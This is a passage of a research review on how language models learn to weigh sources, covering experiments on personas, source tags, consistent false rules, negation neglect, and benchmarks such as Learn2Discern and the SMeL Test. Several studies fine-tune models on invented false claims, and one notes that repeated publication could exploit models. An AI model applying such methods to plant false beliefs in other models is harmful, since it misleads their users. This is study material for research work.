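The two arguments are compatible. To predict a flat-Earth forum and a pilot's log equally well, a model may have to represent the real shape of the Earth and still write "flat" where a forum post would. The model's output can therefore differ from what it represents internally.

### Personas

Joshi and colleagues suggest how a model could form a general notion of truth from such material. No source is right about everything, so the model has to connect sources that are right about different subjects. It can do this if those sources share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call such a group a *persona*. In their example, the BBC and the New York Times would belong to a truthful persona, and the model would treat a new text with the same features as likely to be truthful too.

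The researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chatbot, with questions from TruthfulQA. A simple classifier that read Alpaca's internal activity after the question but before the answer predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automatic grader, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Human graders gave lower figures but saw the same pattern. Fine-tuning Alpaca on ordinary trivia did not make its answers more truthful.

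Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved Alpaca toward a truthful persona it had already learned in pretraining. They acknowledge that some of the gain on TruthfulQA may have come from learning to say "no", since many of its questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31%.

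Pretraining may have taught Alpaca to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, as the researchers suggest, but people still used the truthful answers as labels to teach it which kind to give.

A second experiment shows what kind of training text this requires. The researchers invented arithmetic operators with two possible meanings each, such as addition and subtraction, and for each operator picked one meaning at random to count as true. They then trained small models from scratch on equations written by several simulated sources. In one version, two of the sources used the true meaning of nearly every operator and a third nearly always used the false one. In the other version, each source was right about a different pair of operators.

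The training text also included new sources that used only three of the four operators. One of these sources was right about all three. In the first version, the model predicted that this source would also be right about the fourth operator. In the second version, it mostly predicted that the source would be wrong, because the older source it most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator.

A model can thus use a source's record to predict how reliable it will be on new questions, if sources that are right about one thing tend to be right about others. But the "true" meanings in this experiment were true only because the researchers had picked them. The model had learned to distinguish two groups of sources, and its internal activity contained both groups' answers to each equation, whichever kind of source was writing. Flat-Earth writers who share a vocabulary and a doctrine would be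 an equally recognisable group. A model would learn to write like them when the context calls for it, and this mechanism would not mark them as the group to distrust.

### Learning which outlet to follow

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) asked more directly whether a model can learn from its training text which of two sources is better. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For instance, one outlet might say that a chatbot replies in German, and the other that it replies with telephone codes. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions, which matched one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on this text and then asked it what the other 20 chatbots do.

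| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it in 92% of its answers. This is close to the best strategy for a reader with only these two outlets, which is to always side with the more reliable one. But the test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get models to behave like the chatbot the more reliable outlet had described, the results were inconclusive.

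The model treated TechNews as reliable because TechNews agreed with text that named no source. The model had no other evidence, so when sources disagreed, it in effect accepted the unattributed version and learned which source had agreed with it. If the unattributed text had repeated a fringe doctrine, the model would have treated the outlet that promoted the doctrine as the reliable one.

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on agreement, along with some preferences that models already had. The researchers wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people in different styles and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. The model then favoured facts from newspaper-style texts over facts from novel-style texts 64% of the time, and over facts from social media posts 61% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 60% of the time.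 In the Pythia family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style.

To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers attached invented newspaper names to the biographies and varied how many neutral texts agreed with each group of newspapers. The model had almost no preference when support was equal, but otherwise it favoured the newspapers that more texts agreed with, even about people whom no neutral text mentioned. Li and colleagues could also cancel or reverse the preferences from pretraining in this way. A flat-Earth journal with careful spelling and a sober style would therefore start with an advantage over an accurate but sloppy blog, and would keep it unless enough other text contradicted the journal.

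### Implicit meta-learning

In those experiments, a model learned which of two conflicting claims to repeat. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model's experience with a source can also change how much it learns from that source later. *Meta-learning* means learning how to learn, and it is *implicit* here because nobody designed the training procedure to produce it.

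The researchers used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases. The first stage of fine-tuning combined two kinds of text:

- Questions and answers about an alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen."
- Definitions that say whom an alias stands for, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition begins with a tag, which is a random string of six characters.

There were two tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, although abc lived in the UK according to the answers. The first tag therefore represents a reliable source and the second an unreliable one. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them on its own.

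In the second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions of new aliases. The definitions carried the same two tags, but there were no questions and answers to show whether they were right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed more often with definitions that had carried the reliable tag than with those that had carried the other tag.

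The difference was small but statistically clear. It is surprising because the model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, and differed only in how much it used their content elsewhere. It is also surprising because using the reliable definitions more did not reduce the penalty in the second stage, which had no questions to predict.

In the Pythia family, the effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps partly because smaller models lack the necessary knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect does not depend on pretraining, since a far smaller model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version of it.

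One result doesn't fit a simple account of trust, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain it. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags widened, as expected. But the model did better with definitions carrying a third tag, which it had never seen before, than with those carrying the reliable tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better. Still, the two-stage result is a reason not to assume that a model will be cautious about an unknown source, such as a new website that promotes a fringe doctrine but has no bad record yet.

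The researchers also tested tags that were usually, but not always, reliable. When a tag predicted 95% of the time whether a definition fit the answers in the training text, the model relied more on the tag than on the fit. It absorbed wrong definitions from the usually reliable source more than right ones from the usually unreliable source, even though the answers showed which were which. A reputation this strong would protect a model from most of the claims on a flat-Earth forum, but it would also lead the model to accept a good newspaper's errors and reject the forum's correct eclipse dates.

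It is still unclear why the effect occurs. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the push from the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition would also have helped the model answer the questions. The effect faded when the model learned from more examples at a time, as one theory of this alignment predicts, but the model's overall performance also declined, so the test is inconclusive.

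In this experiment, a source counts as "reliable" if it helps to predict the questions and answers, whether or not they are correct. If the answers came from a flat-Earth forum, the forum's tag would count as reliable and an encyclopedia's as unreliable. In real pretraining, the rest of the collection takes the place of the answers. The method is unsupervised in the sense that nobody labels anything, but it inherits whatever errors are common in the collection. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

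### When the errors follow a rule

How a model treats a false doctrine may depend on whether the doctrine is consistent. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the models could not tell which was right by how often each appeared.

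The errors were random in one version, while in the other the errors in each type of problem all followed the same false rule. For example, whenever a problem required multiplying out *a*(*b* + *c*), the wrong solution gave *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for right solutions by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the right solution than to one wrong solution. This overstates the preference if errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and 5% to each wrong answer. The right answer is more probable in every comparison, even though the model has no overall preference for right over wrong.

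Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(right) / (*P*(right) + sum of *P*(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise wins for the right solution | Random errors: share for the right solution | One false rule: share for the right solution |
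|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model gives the right solution 59.0% of the probability. This preference is real, but much weaker than you would expect from its 87.4% of pairwise wins. Smaller models spread some probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a similar set of problems with no errors, the right solutions still got only 64% on this type of measure.

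Models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth when the wrong solutions followed a single false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3%. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the right solution still got about 55% against random errors and 50% against a false rule. The lack of preference also held for ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favour the originals.

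### The compression explanation

Krestnikov first explained the preference in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it compactly. One rule covers all the correct solutions, but the model has to memorise random errors one by one, so it might favour the correct solutions because they take up less of its limited room. If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated.

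When Krestnikov measured two experiments again using the full share, they no longer seemed to confirm this. The first increased the number of false rules from one to two and chose between them at random for each problem. The right solution's pairwise win rate rose from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at 48%. The model could no longer predict which wrong solution would appear, so it split its probability between the two. Each one then lost to the right solution, even though the model had not moved toward the truth.

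The second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number from a fixed table to a product. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the right solution's share against the one wrong solution in the training text rose from 56% to 72% in the largest model. Its share against all the wrong solutions that the table allowed fell from 56% to 51%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that preference for the right solution increases with the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than an explanation of their results.

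The right solution's share did fall when the model could predict the errors. In a further test, a digit visible in the problem determined which of ten numbers the wrong solution added. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and the share fell to about 44%. However, the right solution still beat the particular wrong one that the pattern selected, and lower confidence in the right answer would also reduce the share, so the result doesn't prove that the models preferred the false system.

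The table with only one entry is an exception to the main finding. It is a single consistent rule, yet the right solution got 56% against it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear which false rules a model resists.

### What this means for a fringe doctrine

Frequency mattered a great deal in these experiments, and most fringe doctrines supply less than half of the text on their subject. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it did so in 90%. Pairwise comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution. Random errors had much less influence. When four of them accompanied each correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

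A small, consistent doctrine should therefore lose to a larger consensus because of its size, whether it is true or false. A movement whose members contradict each other should do worse than a consistent movement of the same size. Flat-Earth writers would be an example to the extent that they disagree about why the Sun sets.

A doctrine might also fail because it conflicts with text on other subjects, as a flat-Earth map conflicts with a pilot's log. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the problems included checks that linked one area of mathematics to another. The right solution then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47% without the checks, and 60% in the largest, up from 51%. These results are consistent with the idea, but Krestnikov measured only pairwise wins in this case, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the effect is real, it is weakest against doctrines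 with few consequences that anyone else records, such as claims about a secret meeting or the afterlife.

### Text that labels a claim as false

Pretraining data also contains explicit warnings, such as fact-checks that quote false claims to refute them. A model that understood these warnings might learn that the claims are false without comparing sources. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often don't learn this.

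The researchers invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, and added several sentences before and after each one saying it was entirely made up. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the documents for one claim at a time. On average, the share of answers that treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the documents had no warnings, it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings made almost no difference. The researchers call this *negation neglect*.

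The model could understand the warnings, since only 15.3% of its answers treated the claim as true when the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training on them. A smaller Qwen model also absorbed claims from documents that labeled them as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true.

Two changes to the documents helped. Adding the correct facts, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the share to 39.9%. Denying the claim within the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", reduced it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. A model should therefore learn correctly from an article that says "the Earth is not flat", but it may learn a flat-Earth pamphlet's claims as true even if the pamphlet is reprinted under the heading "False".

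A further experiment suggests why. The researchers first trained a model on the documents together with examples in which it denied the claim. It learned to predict the documents well while still denying the claim in conversation. When they removed the examples and continued training, the model soon began to treat the claim as true. Training can thus produce a model that takes the warnings into account, but this behavior doesn't last without the examples.

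These results are hard to reconcile with a strong form of implicit meta-learning. If pretraining had taught models to learn less from text that looks unreliable, they should easily have learned less from documents plainly described as false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found only a small effect even after training their model on thousands of examples in which a tag predicted whether a definition was useful. Ordinary text may contain too few documents that say their own contents are false for a model to learn how to treat them.

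Fine-tuning on a single claim is also a harsher test than pretraining, where other documents about the same subject can offset the false ones. Most pages of the Harry Potter novels carry no warning that they are fiction, yet models correctly identify them as fiction, presumably because so much other text discusses them as novels. There may be much less other text about an obscure doctrine. If most documents that mention it either promote it or quote it at length under a warning, a model could absorb the doctrine from both kinds.

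## How well do current models weigh sources when they answer?

Researchers usually test how a model weighs sources by putting claims from named sources in its prompt and recording its answer. The models they test have already been trained on human feedback, which may have taught them which sources to trust, so a good score doesn't show that a model learned to judge sources without supervision. A bad score is more informative, because it means that pretraining and human feedback together did not teach the skill.

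### How far a named outlet moves a model

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called Learn2Discern in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They first ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then tell it that a particular news outlet gave a certain number, and ask, "What do you think now?"

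The number is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so most of the numbers are false. The 132 outlets are real, but they never made these claims. The researchers chose them to range from popular to obscure and from reliable to unreliable, using a score that combines several published ratings of news sites.

They define two kinds of discernment:

- *Source discernment* is the correlation between how far the model's answer moves and how reliable the outlet is.
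- *Truth discernment* is the correlation between how far the answer moves and the improvement that the claim offers, where

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose a model is asked for the Earth's circumference, which is roughly 40,000 km, and first answers 38,000 km. If an outlet reports 40,000 km, the improvement is 2,000 km. If it reports 80,000 km, the improvement is 2,000 − 40,000 = −38,000 km. A discerning model should change its answer more in the first case. Both correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

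The experiment included nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 (2025). The highest source discernment of any model was 0.06. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5.

Another measure compares trials that share a question and a number but name different outlets. Models shifted their answers further toward the number for the more reliable outlet 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties count as half, so a model that ignored every outlet, or one that accepted every number, would also score 50%. The scores therefore show that an outlet's reliability hardly affected the size of the shift, but not that the models shifted at random.

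Wrong first answers moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than toward it (21.3%). Since most of the numbers shown were false, any model that gives weight to news outlets would sometimes be misled. Whether a model keeps a correct answer is a fairer test, and models differed widely on it. When shown a false number, GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct first answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%.

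Models responded more to an outlet's popularity than to its reliability, though both correlations were weak (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. It can be a poor sign, since popular gossip sites scored badly on accuracy in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust experiment.

Larger and newer models were better than smaller and older ones at telling true claims from false, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. This may be because a model can check a claim by reasoning from what it knows, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

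### Two separate faults

A model could have low source discernment because it misjudges outlets, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't act on its judgement. To tell these causes apart, the researchers prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for more reliable outlets.

The models' ratings of outlets correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings, so the models misjudged many outlets. How far they moved correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also often failed to follow their own judgement. This prompt improved source discernment, but only to 0.089.

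Asking a model to decide first whether its original answer was correct made it keep more of its correct answers. Asking it to think step by step improved two of the measures related to truth. Describing the task as Bayesian updating that gives reliable sources more weight improved source discernment, but it also made models update too much overall and abandon more correct answers.

With the basic prompt, the model has only the user's word for what the outlet said. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had confirmed the outlet's claim, and the results were similar.

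### Reputation and reliability

When a model rates an outlet, it is probably recalling the outlet's reputation from what people have written about it. Estimating reliability would instead mean comparing the outlet's claims with the truth, or with the best available substitute, as truth discovery algorithms do. A model that knows only reputations has no basis for rating a website that nobody has reviewed, and it repeats the reviewers' mistakes. Learn2Discern can't distinguish recalling a reputation from estimating reliability, because its standard is a set of published ratings that the models may have read.

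Models' credibility judgments can closely match the reputations of famous outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that processes images, screenshots of the same news articles under eight mastheads and asked whether each came from a credible source. The model's ranking, from the New York Times down to the National Enquirer, had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. With so few outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. All eight are famous, which may be why the agreement is closer than in Learn2Discern.

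Liao and Cao then also varied the articles, making some well sourced and putting warning signs in others. The outlet's name affected the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as the content did, and an article with warning signs still passed as credible under a respected name. This is partly reasonable, because the question was whether the *source* was trustworthy, and one bad article is weak evidence against a newspaper with a long record.

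A source's name can also outweigh content when nobody asks about the source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers that met a user's requirements. They identified which websites each model preferred when items met the same requirements. Most models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

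They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

Hiding the sites' names weakened these preferences, and so did supplying information missing from the listings. Models may therefore use a site's name to guess what a listing leaves out. That is reasonable if the site deserves its reputation, but the experiment didn't measure whether the sites did. Telling a model to disregard such preferences is often not enough, according to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026).

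### Ignoring a bad source

The first task of Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test checks whether models ignore an untrustworthy source. Each model gets one untrustworthy document that answers a question, along with 15 irrelevant ones, and is told to answer "I don't know" if no trustworthy source is available. Most models repeated the document's figure almost every time. OpenAI's o3 did so in at least 99% of cases, even when the document was an unsigned conspiratorial rant. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37% of cases when the document imitated the forum 4chan and in 71% when it was fan fiction.

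Models did much better in the second task, where a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. o3's error rate was 8% or less for all but one pair of sources, while GPT-4o's ranged from 10% to 34%. So a model can prefer the better of two sources and still accept the worse one when it is given only that one. This is a particular risk on obscure subjects, where a fringe website may be the only source.

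In the third task, models write a factual summary based on a reliable and an unreliable document that contain different facts. When the unreliable document was fan fiction or an unsigned rant, o3 used information from it in 42% to 56% of summaries. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote at the start of its reasoning that a fan fiction story was not a factual source, then named the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

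Newer models show a similar gap when the warning sign is in the evidence itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, a source reports customer retention of 49% with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, but the stated sample size of 2,400 would give a margin of about two points.

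When the models reviewed this kind of claim on its own, they caught the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. Across three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a claim increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley measured a model's reliance on a source from 0 (it follows the other sources) to 1 (it adopts that source's number). When they gave GPT-5.4 a checklist of the exact errors to look for, its reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. They conclude that prompts to check the statistics produce blanket scepticism, because the prompts also lowered trust in valid numbers, but this seems slightly too strong given the size of that difference. However, writing such a checklist requires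 knowing the errors in advance.

### Kinds of source and the effect of repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using invented sources so that the models could not rely on a known reputation. Each model was given two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's profession. The study then measured how much adding the sources' names changed the probability of each answer.

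Eleven of the models trusted both government agencies and newspapers more than private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, a preference for popularity like the one in Learn2Discern.

When a social media user's table appeared twice, models came to prefer it to the government's. The second copy shifted the models' probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average, while a matching table from a different user shifted them by 34. Naming two users above a single table shifted them by only 6 points. So the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported the claim. Anyone who can publish a claim many times, such as a state propaganda network, could exploit this.

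Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. The training doesn't need truth labels, but it preserves those preferences whether or not the preferred sources are reliable.

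Some newer models can distinguish repetition from independent evidence if the prompt states where each report comes from, though web pages rarely state this so plainly. *What Counts as Evidence?* tested models with two speakers who passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. Giving the speakers separate observations instead of the same one changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed choices by 2 points, adding a second speaker with the same observation changed them by 6, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by 59.

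Models can also give more weight to an unsupported claim of expertise than to a majority opinion. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence saying that somebody had chosen a particular wrong answer. The four models they tested switched to that answer 41% of the time when the sentence said "a subject expert" had chosen it, and 12.5% of the time when it said "most people" had. In the expert version, Gemma 4 31B switched 66% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 37% and GPT-5.4 17%. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway.

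### Trust from a track record

A track record is better evidence of reliability than a title or a famous name. *What Counts as Evidence?* also tests models with two sources that disagree about a fact, one of which was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swap the two records and measure how much the model's choices change.

They don't treat either choice as correct. But a weighted vote would give no weight to the source that is right only half the time, so a reader with no other information should follow the one with the better record. Swapping the records should then reverse every choice, a change of 100 percentage points.

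| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All these models could say which record was better, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on it. Prompts can narrow this gap. For the older Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about the sources raised the change from 1 point to 26, and listing the facts with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.

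Models also differ in how much a source's stated accuracy affects them. When Ravikiran and Vohra described the source of a wrong answer as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, Gemma 4 31B switched to the wrong answer in 1%, 9% and 59% of cases. Qwen3-32B switched in 27%, 28% and 26% of cases, so the stated accuracy made almost no difference.

In real use, a model would often have to work out a source's track record itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) show a model how several peer models answered five earlier questions, and then how they answer a new one. By the researchers' definition, this history has no answer key, so the model has to grade the earlier answers from its own knowledge.

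To test whether a model uses the history, the researchers reverse the peers' roles on the new question, so that the peer that was always right gives a wrong answer and the one that was always wrong gives a right answer. A model that relies on the history should do much worse. But the reversal made little difference to two small models, trained by rewarding correct answers, when they could read the peers' reasoning, because they were mostly judging the new answers rather than the peers. Qwen 2.5-3B, for instance, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems.

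Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages. The model first sees only the history and describes how reliable each peer is. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own description, but not the history. A persuasive new answer can't change the description, because the model has already written it. With this method, reversing the roles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%, so the model was relying on the history.

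The method helped most when one peer was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% without the history to 100% with the two-stage method, and GPT-5.2's rose from 92.5% to 97.5%. The test had only 40 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro gained four correct answers and GPT-5.2 gained two. With ordinary peers of mixed ability, the gains were smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes did worse.

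The large models needed no extra training for this. For the small ones, the researchers added a reward for naming the reliable peer, which requires labels identifying that peer. Without such labels, the method depends on whether the model knows enough to grade the peers' earlier answers and whether peers that were right before are right again.

### When the subject changes

A source's good record on one subject may be weak evidence of its reliability on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how much models rely on a source's record on one subject when judging its claims about another. The prompt describes an invented village where two residents forecast the river's level each week. It lists twenty weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one resident was right 18 times and the other 10.

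One of the forecasters then endorses an explanation for a local event, and the model rates the explanation's truth from 0 to 100. For example, the forecaster might attribute a recurring summer fever to the goat pens on the east bank or to the spirits of the burial ground. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were when the better forecaster endorsed the explanation.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
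|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Without an endorsement, the models rated the spiritual explanations at 7 or below, so perhaps no forecaster could have made them believable. Guan therefore repeated the test with a prompt that placed the model in a village where people believe in spirits. Ratings of spiritual explanations without an endorsement rose to between 26 and 63. With this prompt, the forecaster's record affected Qwen3.5-27B's ratings of spiritual and natural explanations about equally. For the two Claude models and GPT-5, the record still added 25 to 27 points to natural explanations and only 5 to 9 to spiritual ones.

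In the original village, the better forecaster's record also counted for less when the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water. The difference was about 5 to 18 points on natural explanations, even though the forecasts were just as accurate.

None of this is clearly a mistake. A good record on river levels is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits. It is arguably weak evidence of knowledge about goat pens and fevers too, but five of the six models gave it considerable weight on those topics.

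The same models also separated science from religion more sharply than people do. In a survey across 24 countries, people rated vague New Age statements as more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. Most of the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, but they generally favoured the scientist after Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary. In another test, the models answered as survey participants who were told that a trusted expert had called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". Their confidence ratings fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a seven-point scale for scientific beliefs but barely changed for religious ones, whereas the human participants had lost confidence in both.

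Guan suggests that models may have learned this division from how people write about science and religion, or from later training that rewards respectful answers about faith. Testing the same models before and after that training could help show which it was.

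## Should a model discount claims that nobody has argued against?

Writers also respond to one another's claims. A physics teacher replies to a flat-Earth pamphlet, a reader corrects a newspaper, and one historian disputes another's theory. A model could use these *rebuttals*, or published arguments against a claim, even if it knew nothing about who wrote them.

One proposal is to give less weight to any claim that nobody has argued against, because nobody has tested it. This *discount rule* is attractive because it needs no labels. In *Recursion in AI is scary. But let’s talk solutions*, Oleg Trott starts from the same problem, that much of the text on the internet is wrong and a model trained on it can't be trusted. Trott proposes labeling some of the text "true" and some "false", leaving the rest "unknown", and having the model generate only the "true" kind. But this method is supervised,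 so somebody has to label the text. One commenter suggested sorting the text into clusters and having a language model describe each one, including how factual it seems. That model would need some basis for its estimate, and rebuttals might provide one.

### The value of surviving criticism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that we may rely on an opinion only if other people are free to attack it. He wrote that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

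Mill's argument doesn't quite support discounting a claim because nobody has argued against it. He required that critics have every opportunity to contest an opinion, not that they do so. He remarked that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, and he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved. He did worry that people who never hear an objection forget the reasons for their beliefs, so he advised imagining opponents if no real ones exist and giving them the best arguments available.

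*The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a forum essay, is a closer match. It discusses arguments that neither experiment nor history can settle yet, mainly the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. According to the essay, a reader who finds no flaw in such an argument has learned little, because the flaw may be subtle, but it is much better evidence if many knowledgeable critics have looked for a flaw and found none. The author attributes 30% of the AI argument's strength to the argument itself and 70% to the failure of its critics.

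This reasoning relies on a rule of probability. Your confidence in a claim before you see new evidence must equal the average of the confidence levels you might have afterward, weighted by how likely each is. So if successful criticism would lower your confidence, failed criticism must raise it.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and critics who examine claims of this kind find an apparently decisive objection to 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. If they find an objection, the claim's probability falls to 14%. If they look and find nothing, it rises to 69%. The first outcome has a 35% chance and the second a 65% chance, so the weighted average is still 50%.

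A claim that nobody has examined stays at 50%. It deserves less confidence than a claim that has survived criticism, but the argument gives no reason to put it below 50%.

The bonus also depends on the quality of the criticism. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a computer could generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism without changing anyone's confidence in it. If the critics in the example found decisive objections to only 12% of false claims and 10% of true ones, their failure to find one against a claim would raise the probability that it is true from 50% to just 50.6%.

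The same commenter also argued that if a hundred experts make the same flawed objection, the repetitions hardly count. The essay's author replied that the repetition would show the experts had no better objection. The commenter answered that they might all have stopped at the first thing that looked wrong and missed a deeper problem.

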